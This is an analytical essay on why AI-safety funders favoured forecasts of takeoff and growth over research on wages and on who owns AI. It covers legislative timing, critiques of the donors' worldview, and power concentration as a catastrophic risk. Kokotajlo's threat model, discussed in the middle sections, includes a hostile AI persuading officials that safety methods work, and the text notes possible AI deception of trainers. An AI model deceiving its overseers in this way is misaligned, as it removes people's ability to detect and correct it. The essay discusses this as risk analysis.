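The donors' forecasts are very uncertain. In his 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave takeoff a 10% chance of lasting less than about four months and a 10% chance of lasting more than 20 years. With a range that wide, many decisions will be the same whether his median is three years or five. The forecasts are most valuable for decisions where a difference of a few years matters a lot.

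### Decisions that depend on timing

One such decision is how much to prepare before there is clear evidence of danger. A warning shot is a smaller failure that reveals a risk while there is still time to act. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reasoned that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warning shots, and that fewer people will be paying attention when they come. A faster takeoff also shortens the period in which researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are too weak to do lasting harm. He expected safety research in that period to be unusually productive. A donor who expects a long takeoff can save some money for that period, while one who expects a short takeoff has to fund more research on today's weaker systems.

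Timing also affects whether donors should spend now or later. In 2015 Open Philanthropy worried that if the largest risks were decades away, early grants would be redundant, because others would do the most important work once the dangers were closer and easier to understand. A year later Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist, because donors often have the most effect by slowly building fields and organizations. He would still have funded the area if the chance had been negligible, but at a lower priority. By 2017, Dewey was asking whether each grant would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years.

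The sense of urgency has grown since then. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) described a "narrow window" in which philanthropy could have an outsized effect. It argued that outside donors could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

Davidson pointed out that a slower takeoff goes with an earlier arrival of AI that can do everything. If the computing power needed for full automation is fixed, a longer takeoff has to begin with weaker systems. These start automating research earlier, which brings full automation closer. Donors who expect a slow takeoff can hope for more warning but may face an earlier deadline.

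Safety rules raise a similar problem. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage. A popular compromise since then is the if-then commitment, in which a company agrees in advance to apply certain safeguards if tests find a certain dangerous ability. This lets everyone wait for evidence, but it fails if the harm arrives before the safeguards are ready. The evidence can come sooner than people expect. Coefficient Giving cited a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory problems. AI models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

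It is less clear how a forecast should affect whether to slow AI down. Dewey doubted that donors had good ways to slow it, given how much money was going into speeding it up, and he noted that safety researchers need fairly capable systems to study. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president at the time, quoted a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who wasn't sure whether speeding AI up or slowing it down was safer. Faster development might produce growth that makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to build safeguards. Growth economists can help assess the first possibility, and takeoff forecasters the second. A one-year delay adds a third to the time available if takeoff lasts three years, but only a tenth if it lasts ten.

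### A law that takes four years

Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law on dangerous AI and two more to set up an agency that can enforce it.

| When lawmakers start | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| When takeoff begins | Enforcement starts 1 year too late | Enforcement starts 6 years before takeoff ends |
| Halfway through takeoff | 2.5 years too late | 1 year before takeoff ends |

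If lawmakers need four years to prepare, they would have to start a year before a three-year takeoff began to be ready by its end. At that point, AI would be able to do less than a fifth of cognitive work, and evidence of danger might be thin. In a ten-year takeoff, they could watch AI develop for six years and still finish on time.

Davidson estimates about a 50% chance that takeoff will last less than three years and a 20% chance that it will last more than ten. On those estimates, a law that takes four years would more likely than not come too late, even if work on it began on the first day of takeoff. If work began after six years of waiting for evidence, the law would have only about a 20% chance of arriving in time.

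Even this is optimistic, since AI could become dangerous well before it can do everything. If it became dangerous halfway through a ten-year takeoff, a law begun on the first day would take effect only a year before then.

A donor who expects takeoff to last three years should therefore pay people to draft laws and train officials before the public demands either. In that case, delaying AI by one year would also be just enough for a law begun on the first day of takeoff to take effect in time. A donor who expects ten years could reasonably spend more on finding out which dangers are real, so that the eventual law is a good one.

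### Where a wage forecast would help

None of these calculations includes wages. Even if economists proved that labor's share of income would fall from 60% to 15%, takeoff would be just as fast, AI would be just as hard to control, and legislatures would still need two years to pass a law. This is the core of the donors' case, and it seems right for most of the decisions above.

The main exception is politics. When an audience member asked about employment, Dewey said it was an important strategic question whether something like self-driving trucks would make governments react dramatically to AI in the short term, and that Open Philanthropy would like to fund an answer. He also said that regulation and other practical obstacles might hold back a technology for years, so that its effects would arrive all at once when the obstacles were gone.

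In the example of the four-year law, angry voters might push a legislature to act in one year instead of two. Or the legislature might spend both years protecting truck drivers and never get to dangerous AI. If a donor knew that mass job losses would come before the most dangerous systems, they could prepare for either outcome, perhaps by having a safety proposal ready to attach to a jobs bill.

Expected wages also affect the case for slowing AI down. If automation would soon cut most people's pay, a slower pace would have benefits apart from safety, and safety advocates could find allies among workers. If wages would instead rise for another decade, a delay would cost workers money and give them reason to oppose it. In some of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise for most of the automation process.

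A wage forecast might even improve the takeoff forecast, because investment depends partly on who expects to receive the income. It would also matter a great deal to the same donor's programs for poor people. According to Arizona State University, Coefficient Giving put out a call in June 2026 for work on how global health funders should revise their priorities and cost-effectiveness measures for a world with transformative AI. Funders can hardly do that without some view of what people in poor countries will earn.

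For preventing catastrophe, though, research on wages is most useful if it predicts which workers will lose income, in what year and in which countries. Proving that the labor share tends to zero in the long run helps much less, because the political reaction would come long before then.

### The donors' position in 2025

Nine years after Karnofsky's post, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the focus on the highest-stakes risks had not changed. They were most worried about extreme misuse, people losing control of AI, and military and information systems changing too fast for governments to manage. They did not single out jobs or inequality as dangers. They did consider forecasts of timelines and takeoff speeds valuable, because such forecasts help society see what is coming.

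They also wanted AI safety to keep the support of both main US parties. They didn't apply this to economics, but the implication is fairly clear. Taxes and redistribution are among the issues that most divide the parties, and an organization known for wanting to tax capital might struggle to win conservative votes for safety testing. This is a good reason to keep such proposals out of safety lobbying, but a much weaker reason not to fund research on them, since a donor can pay economists who never speak to a legislator.

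Berger and Oehlsen were also skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They often found such rules too restrictive, and they typically doubted regulation that would do little about the worst cases. Although these views concern laws rather than studies, a funder who holds them will probably have little use for research whose natural conclusion is a new labor regulation.

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen gave the division of labor as part of the reason for concentrating on the worst cases. They argued that these cases are extremely bad, that markets neglect them, and that Open Philanthropy is very small compared with everyone else who funds, studies or regulates AI. The point about markets also supports paying Epoch to publish data on AI progress, because there is often little commercial incentive to produce it.

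Catastrophic risks also lack a natural group of voters, since most of the potential victims have not been harmed yet. Workers who lose their jobs in a rich country can vote, strike and complain to their representatives. The world's poorest people have little money and no vote in rich countries. Berger and Oehlsen gave this as the reason the donor has separate programs on their health and incomes, which have historically been its biggest focus. If this argument is right, work on AI and jobs should start with poor countries, which the 2026 call does emphasize.

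The weak point in this argument is the claim that the donor is small. Open Philanthropy was tiny next to the AI industry, but Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a concentrated share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It said that other donors could correct its blind spots, and that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. In a field as small as the economics of full automation, a donor of this size can strongly influence which questions economists study. A division of labor also requires others to do the rest of the work. If governments and other foundations are not paying for research on who would own the machines, this part of the case gives the donors no reason not to fund it.

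### The objection that output is the wrong measure

Some of the strongest criticism of growth forecasts comes from people who agree with the donors about catastrophe. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought this could easily happen before world output began to speed up.

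Speeding up the world economy is slow and expensive. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces. Gaining political power may require much less. Kokotajlo imagined a single very capable system that costs $1 million a day to run. That is far too expensive for ordinary office work, but a political faction might pay it for a brilliant strategist. A hostile system might only need to persuade officials that the existing safety methods worked and that the critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret, in which case it would add little to output.

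His historical example was European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear that Europe would prevail. But world growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so an economist watching output would have noticed the change about 150 years late.

Kokotajlo also criticized a popular definition of slow takeoff from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. This means that annual growth of about 19% has to come before annual growth of 100%. Kokotajlo described a future that meets the definition but is still a disaster. A government builds an AI as capable as a person, but each hour of its thinking costs $10,000, so it hardly affects the economy. The AI is still clever enough to neutralize its opponents.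 Growth then rises gradually as costs fall, and economists record a slow takeoff that began after people had lost control. In another of his scenarios, growth jumps from 3% to 300%, which doesn't count as slow takeoff even though there were years of obvious warnings.

Events since 2020 support a modest version of this argument. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse, according to Coefficient Giving. World output was still growing at about 3% a year, so no one could have detected this dangerous ability from economic growth, though the ability did not mark a point of no return.

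In a later note on his own post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. AI products might take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could use one generation to raise output in the months or years before a much better one existed. Christiano also objected to the example of European conquest, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously.

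In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another reader argued that growth was already picking up by 1700 and that data for individual countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure, because growth would probably speed up there first, but he thought most of his points still applied. This seems right, since a secret or very expensive system would be nearly as hard to detect from American output as from world output.

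Davidson accepted much of the objection. His *Takeoff speeds report* notes that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. He based his main measure on the tasks AI can do, but still reported output because it tends to move with military power and technological progress. In the summary for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that delays in adoption would shorten the time between AI adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone. He thought the ability to kill everyone could plausibly come first.

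The objection therefore weakens forecasts of explosive growth more than forecasts of timing. A donor who waits for growth to reach 30%, or even 5%, could act far too late. Research like Roodman's and Davidson's 2021 report is still useful for its original purpose of checking whether forecasts of transformative AI were economically absurd, but it is a poor guide to when the danger will arrive. Forecasts of takeoff and computing power withstand the objection better because they concern what AI can do. But Davidson's model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or understand its own situation, and those abilities may matter more than the share of office work AI can automate.

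Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. He asked whether there would be smaller failures to learn from, whether the leading systems would differ from one another, how worried people would be, how strange the world would already have become, and whether progress would be spread widely or concentrated in a few projects. He admitted that these conditions are hard to define precisely, and the main advantage of output as a measure is that it is easier to define. But the question of concentration is about who controls AI, and a forecaster could predict growth perfectly without learning anything about that.

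Wage data would not solve the problem of late warning, because pay and employment, like output, change only after firms adopt AI. Davidson expected shorter delays inside the AI companies, because research has no customers to reassure and fewer regulations to satisfy. If AI replaces people quickly anywhere, it will probably replace AI researchers first, so data on how much of their work it already does could give an earlier warning than the national accounts.

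## The case that the research agenda reflects the donors' worldview

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how to measure takeoff, but both assumed that the reason to measure it was to prevent a catastrophe. Critics of the AI safety field question that assumption. They argue that a small group with a lot of money and an unusual moral outlook decided which questions about AI matter, and that work and wealth got too little attention as a result.

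### The critics' case

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made this charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), a month after Bankman-Fried's business collapsed. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI. In her view, it had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

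She and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped effective altruism with six related ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, and traced their roots to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats this history and describes AI safety as an insular community with overlapping funding. The history doesn't show whether the donors chose the right research, because people can reach a correct conclusion from a bad starting point. The overlap in funding is more relevant, since researchers who depend on the same few donors may avoid questions those donors find uninteresting.

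AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, has a more detailed objection. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that long-term risks are serious but think that a focus on extinction only looks neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a donor who works on it seems to take no side, and nobody has to answer divisive questions, such as which AI systems people want, who should build them and under what constraints. They also object that multiplying a small probability by countless future generations produces a number that no present harm can match, and that this calculation excludes the view that some rights should not be traded for benefits elsewhere.

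This is a fair criticism of the strongest form of longtermism, but it fits the donors' staff less well. The Open Philanthropy employees who judged a 2023 essay contest on AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, at anywhere from about 5% to about 50%, according to Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. People who believe those numbers don't need to count trillions of future lives to justify working on the problem. They may be badly wrong, and Loi and colleagues point out that such figures are personal judgments about something unprecedented, but that dispute is more about facts than morals.

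Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they concede that only empirical research could show how common the bias is. A donor should give a long chain less weight than a short one, but shouldn't dismiss it merely because it is long. If each of the three links had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would hold one time in eight, which is still higher than the lowest of the judges' estimates for AI.

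Of the critics, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) come closest to the subject of wages, in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They argue that safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, while the greatest immediate risk may be to people's livelihoods and their control over their own work. They cite a study finding that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT's release. Workers whose skills AI can copy lose bargaining power, whereas investors are largely safe because their wealth comes from capital. Hazra and colleagues want support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work AI companies use as training data, and a larger role for workers in policy.

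Their case is mostly about harm that has already begun. A donor persuaded by it would pay for retraining, labor law and studies of particular occupations, but not necessarily for models of who owns the machines after full automation. A safety donor could follow all their advice and still know very little about the futures that Korinek and Suh or Trammell and Patel describe.

### Interests, outlook and selection

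Critics often treat several explanations as one. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society wrote that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists seem to constrain what computer scientists can publish. But wealth and ideology are different causes, and a field can also narrow without either if like-minded people hire and train each other.

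Donors have a financial interest in the research agenda if some research could lower the value of what they own. The fortunes behind the largest safety donors came from technology companies, and Tallinn was an early investor in two AI companies, so a successful campaign to tax AI profits heavily could cost some of them money. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics suits investors because it concentrates on risks that don't threaten current business models. Companies keep their profits as long as AI stays under control, and losing those profits would no longer matter if it didn't.

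This argument leaves out the cost of safety policy. Mandatory tests, liability for accidents and delays to new models would all cost AI companies money long before any catastrophe. Coefficient Giving has also invited research on liability and antitrust, and in 2026 it suggested a research program that covers taxing income from capital. Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, is another donor with a technology fortune that also funds work on lost jobs. Its *Advancing quantitative social science research* offered economists up to $200,000 for experiments on subjects that include worker displacement. This does not prove that money never influences donors, but a donor whose main aim was to protect a fortune would be unlikely to commission a study of how to tax it.

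A donor's outlook could produce the same neglect without any financial motive. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues complain that effective altruists are too often uncritical of existing political and economic institutions, for instance when they encourage people to choose high-paying careers. Jecker and colleagues would start instead with the power of the largest AI companies. On this account, a donor might take the ownership of those companies for granted and so never think of funding research on it.

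Selection works through careers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, looking at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI and takes a job at a company, then spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student meets the same moral convictions and ways of arguing at each stage. If people who enter the field this way rarely think of proposing research on wages, such research can be scarce without anyone rejecting a proposal.

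Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the social side of this in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for many of the programs that train safety researchers. Researchers, funders and company employees often live and work close together, and many are friends or couples. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing people this way saves time but presumably makes it harder for an outside labor economist to get noticed.

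Funders can also steer a field without giving orders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of one kind of technical research on the views of Anthropic's leaders "and associated grantmakers". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) similarly argues that research on human beings struggles to gain ground, whatever its merits, when leading figures in the field don't use or value it.

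Cost is a more innocent explanation for the same gap. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, according to *Studying People to Study AI*, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. That might explain a shortage of surveys and field experiments on work, but not a shortage of theory, because a model of wages costs about as much as a model of growth.

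The critics sometimes describe the field as more uniform than it is. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed AI safety research and found that it addresses a wide range of risks beyond existential ones. The selection account therefore fits the community around the safety donors better than everyone who works on safety. Even in that community, many people would probably agree that their field exists to prevent harm from AI, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests, although they often speak and act as if it were narrower. Under that broader definition, a collapse in wages would count as a safety problem.

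### Where values enter the calculation

The donors argue that growth and timing are more relevant to their decisions than wages are. But relevance depends on a decision's goal, which depends partly on two numbers that can't be determined from data alone. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* recommends that economists think about both numbers before choosing a problem.

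One is the pure discount rate, the rate at which welfare loses importance merely because it comes later. Suppose humanity will survive for another 10,000 years at its present size unless AI destroys it. With no discounting, those years count as 10,000. At a discount rate of *r*, a very long series of years counts as only about

1/*r*

years. At 1.5% a year, the 10,000 years count as about 67.

Suppose a donor can fund either a tax project that would make each of the next ten years 0.01% better for everyone or a safety project that would slightly lower the risk of extinction. The better choice depends on how much the safety project would lower that risk and on which years the donor counts.

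| What the donor counts | Years at stake | Smallest cut in extinction risk that beats the tax project |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 years, no discounting | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| All 10,000 years, discounted at 1.5% | 67 | 1 in 72,000 |
| Only people alive now (40 more years each), no discounting | 40 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Only people alive now, discounted at 1.5% | 30 | 1 in 32,000 |

In the top row, a safety project that cuts the risk by one in a million is ten times as good as the tax project, but in the row below it is about 14 times worse. The two rows differ only in the donor's values. A donor who could cut the risk by one in 10,000, however, would choose the safety project in every row. Longtermism therefore matters most for speculative projects with tiny effects on the risk, which include a good deal of research.

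The other number is the degree of inequality aversion, or how much more an extra dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often give each dollar a weight of

(average income / recipient's income)^η

If η is 0, all dollars count equally. If η is 1, a dollar to someone on a tenth of the average income is worth ten times as much as a dollar to someone on the average income. Economists call this case logarithmic utility, and it makes a 1% raise equally valuable to everyone. If η is 2, the poorer person's dollar is worth 100 times as much.

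These weights change the value of economic growth. In the village of 100 people where ten own all the capital, the labor share starts at 60% and output doubles from $10 million to $20 million. For each possible labor share after the doubling, the table shows what percentage change, applied equally to everyone's original income, would be as good as that outcome.

| Labor share after output doubles | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
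|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +100% | +100% | +100% |
| 30% | +100% | +12% | +1% |
| 15% | +100% | −39% | −49% |

If η is 0, an output forecast is enough to judge the outcome, but if η is 1, doubling output can be as good as doubling everyone's income or as bad as cutting it by 39%, depending entirely on the labor share. Claiming that a growth forecast is more relevant than a wage forecast therefore involves an ethical choice about η.

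Open Philanthropy used logarithmic utility in its own work on global health. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explained that the program counted $1 for a person who earns $500 a year as equal to $100 for a person who earns $50,000. It valued a change in income at

$50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + percentage change) × number of years

By this formula, the three futures in the village are worth about $3.5 million, $0.6 million and minus $2.5 million a year, although output rises by $10 million in each. Oehlsen called the questions behind such choices "largely philosophical" and said they had many plausible answers.

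Her article makes it hard to argue that the donor was indifferent to inequality, although she was not describing the program on catastrophic risk. A donor can care a great deal about the poor and still fund nothing on wages in a program that compares every problem with extinction, because even losing half of everyone's income looks small by comparison.

In practice, the global health framework weighs only two outcomes, higher incomes and extra years of life, as Plant (2022) pointed out in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*. Neither covers who has power over whom, so the framework could undervalue research on the ownership of AI even though it gives the poor so much weight.

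*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* suggests that someone unsure how to weigh present against future people could look for problems that affect both. Its example is unemployment, which causes suffering now and might also destabilize a political system and lead to lasting totalitarian rule. By this reasoning, an uncertain donor would spend at least a little on distribution as a hedge.

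### Evidence that fits both explanations

The donors could be right that growth and timing matter more for their decisions, and their outlook could also have made them likely to think so. Much of the evidence is therefore less useful than either side thinks.

In 2016, before most of the research existed, Karnofsky published his reasons for giving job losses a lower priority, so nobody can have invented those reasons later to excuse the result. But the worldview is older than his reasons. Open Philanthropy grew out of an organization that effective altruists founded, and people with that worldview would naturally have found his reasons convincing.

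Coefficient Giving told applicants to its AI governance call that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve their odds, but that it expected many strong applicants to hold very different views from its staff. This is weak evidence of bias, because almost any funder prefers applicants who understand its purpose. Its preference for grantees who are "scope sensitive" is stronger evidence. The term usually means that their concern grows with the number of individuals affected. This habit is useful for comparing disasters, but it is also a moral commitment, and a scholar who thinks that people's rights can't be added up in this way may not share it.

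The 2023 essay contest is better evidence, because Open Philanthropy paid for work that disputed its views. It offered $225,000 in prizes and received 135 entries. The winners listed in Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* include an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years and another that puts the chance that AI systems will deceive their trainers by default below 1%. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

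But all of this disagreement was about dates and probabilities. Contestants had to estimate either the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 or the chance that people would lose control of it with catastrophic results. The judges gave two-thirds of the score for changing their beliefs about those questions and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved. An essay arguing that Open Philanthropy should care more about who owns AI would not have addressed either question.

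In a comment on the announcement by Schukraft and Favaloro, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for outside judges, since uniform groups that choose their own members are prone to groupthink. Schukraft shared his concern. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff, and he worried that the staff would miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he defended the choice of judges, saying the purpose was to change the staff's own thinking. An Open Philanthropy organizer later said that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton".

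The contest is good evidence that the donor was open to correction about facts, but very little evidence of whether it was open to correction about its aims. Both explanations predict openness about facts, because a funder looking for information to guide its decisions wants facts about timing and risk, while a funder with a fixed worldview may welcome any argument that doesn't challenge its values.

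Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is similarly ambiguous evidence. Longview wants to prevent a small group from using AI to gain extreme control over everyone else, and thinks key steps toward such control could come within five years. A safety donor was willing to pay for research on a distributional question once concentrated power looked like a route to catastrophe. One would expect this both from donors who focus on decision-relevance and from donors who think only catastrophes are important enough to study.

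### Evidence that separates them

Economists without funding from safety donors also took an economic singularity seriously. Nordhaus designed his seven tests to detect one, and in 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled how AI might produce one. This counts against the strongest version of the worldview explanation, that only longtermists are interested in explosive growth.

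But these economists studied growth and distribution together. Nordhaus included wages and capital's share of income in his tests. Aghion and his co-authors asked how AI would change the division of income between labor and capital. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz began with inequality in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, and studied how policy could counter it even in a singularity where machines come to dominate human labor. So someone who takes very capable AI seriously can easily study both. The donors' narrower focus came from something else, either the aim of preventing catastrophe or a habit of not thinking about income shares.

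Such economists were rare. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu complained that his profession was unwilling even to consider AI that could replace most workers. He thought economists had heard too many false predictions of a technological revolution, and he agreed with his host that some worry about their reputations. If he is right, donors had a good reason to pay for growth research that universities wouldn't produce. But they had an equally good reason to pay for research on ownership after full automation, because economists who reject the premise won't study that either. So neglect by other economists can't explain why the donors favored one subject over the other.

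The interview also contains a hint of selection. Besiroglu put the chance of very high growth this century at close to 80%, well above Davidson's best guess for explosive growth. People who expect explosive growth have more reason to spend years studying it, so a donor who funds the subject will tend to hear from believers. (The review that Besiroglu wrote with Erdil was more cautious.)

Researchers funded by safety donors did write about wages. Epoch published Barnett's forecast that pay could fall below subsistence, and later a classification of proposals for redistribution. Coefficient Giving then made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, whereas donors who wanted to suppress the subject would have complained or stopped funding it. This is strong evidence against the material-interest explanation and against the idea that the field forbids the topic. It is also a slight problem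 for the donors' account, because researchers who could choose their own questions evidently thought wages were worth some of their time.

Open Philanthropy's treatment of a question it considered relevant is harder for the donors to explain. Dewey said in 2017 that it would like to fund research on how governments would react to job losses, but its main economics grants over the next several years went to computing trends and forecasting. If relevance alone had guided the donor, it should have made a substantial grant on this question. A shortage of good applicants or staff time would produce the same record, but a field that mostly recruits people with other interests will often be short of good applicants on this question.

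The most informative comparison is between two programs at Coefficient Giving. Its call on AI governance left out wages and taxes, but its June 2026 call on global health and wellbeing asked for research on both. The programs shared the organization's history, its ties to effective altruism and its largest donor, but had different goals. The difference between the calls is very hard to explain by material interest or by a general indifference to inequality among effective altruists, but it is what one would expect if each program funds the research that serves its own goal.

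The goals don't explain the delay, though. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had both a formula that gave extra weight to the incomes of the poor and a report that took explosive growth seriously. Together, these implied that the value of explosive growth would depend on who received the income. Yet in 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* still acknowledged that the vast majority of the organization's work on health, science and economic growth was not focused on the possibility of transformative AI. For about five years nobody was responsible for the distribution of the gains, because the employees who expected AI to transform the economy were working on catastrophe, while those who weighted income by need were mostly planning for a world much like the present one.

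## The case that ownership of AI is itself a catastrophic-risk question

Some people who share the donors' fear of catastrophe think that whoever owns or controls advanced AI could hold power over everyone else, perhaps permanently, and that this would be a disaster comparable to the ones safety donors already work on. If they are right, the donors made a mistake by their own standard when they kept distribution out of the program on catastrophic risk.

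Several of them come from inside the field. Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's reports on explosive growth and takeoff, is now at the research group Forethought. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) introduced him as having recently turned to the threat of people using AI to stage a coup. Davidson wrote a paper on the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

In an essay on capital, AGI and human ambition, the writer Rudolf Laine argued that AI able to replace workers would make money more powerful and people without money less so. Rich people often struggle to turn money into results today, because talented workers are scarce, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to work for them. But a company could copy a talented AI as many times as it could afford to. People born without wealth would lose the usual ways of rising, such as founding a company, and today's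 ranking of rich and poor could become permanent.

Drago and Laine included this essay in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which argues more broadly that governments and companies would stop investing in ordinary people once they no longer needed them.

### Why governments and companies look after people

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organizations take care of ordinary people. People bring in money through their work and taxes, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power, for instance by voting or rebelling. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies serve free meals because programmers could take jobs elsewhere.

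Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that much of this protection is unintended. People deliberately steer governments and markets by voting and by choosing what to buy. But an economy that runs on human labor also has to keep its workers alive and capable, and a government has to avoid antagonizing the people who staff its army and police. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, so the dependence is easy to overlook.

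The main evidence comes from what economists call the resource curse. Governments of countries that depend on oil or minerals need taxpayers less, and these countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

Some of the evidence supports the argument less than it first appears to. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so the need for taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they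 face a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. But these shares are a poor warning sign by themselves. Norway and Congo depend on resources almost equally, yet Norway has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and Congo is one of the five poorest countries in the world.

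Institutions seem to matter more. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for rich democracies, though oil could not replace their voters' work, as AI might.

They also cite the older shift from bronze to iron weapons, which may fit AI better. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. AI could similarly change who can fight, as well as who pays for the government.

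Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor it doesn't value much, above all the elderly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, add that public social spending in developed countries has risen over the past hundred years from less than 10% of output to 15–35%.

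Payments to the elderly are good evidence that people don't have to be productive to receive support. But the elderly can vote, and most workers have old parents and expect to grow old themselves. The payments come from societies where most adults still have some economic leverage, so they can't show what would happen if almost nobody had any.

The first step is therefore only partly right. Governments do respond to incentives, but the threat of losing power seems to matter at least as much as the need for taxes, and elections can create that threat even if no one's labor is needed.

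### What changes when nobody needs workers

Full automation by definition ends the need for human work. It would also end most tax revenue from wages if the labor share falls toward zero, as most models predict. This part of the argument relies directly on distributional economics, and *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both use Korinek and Suh's simulations to show how wages could collapse.

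A government could tax the owners of the machines instead. Drago and Laine fear that competition would discourage this, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but their share of income and their influence over the economy shrink. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or companies stop supplying the things people need.

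Suppose that in the village of 100 people, where ten own all the capital, output rises tenfold to $100 million and wages fall to nothing. The ninety villagers without capital would lose the $5.4 million they used to earn between them, which was 54% of the village's income. A tax of just 5.4% of output would replace it, but their share of income would still fall from 54% to 5.4%, and they would depend entirely on the tax.

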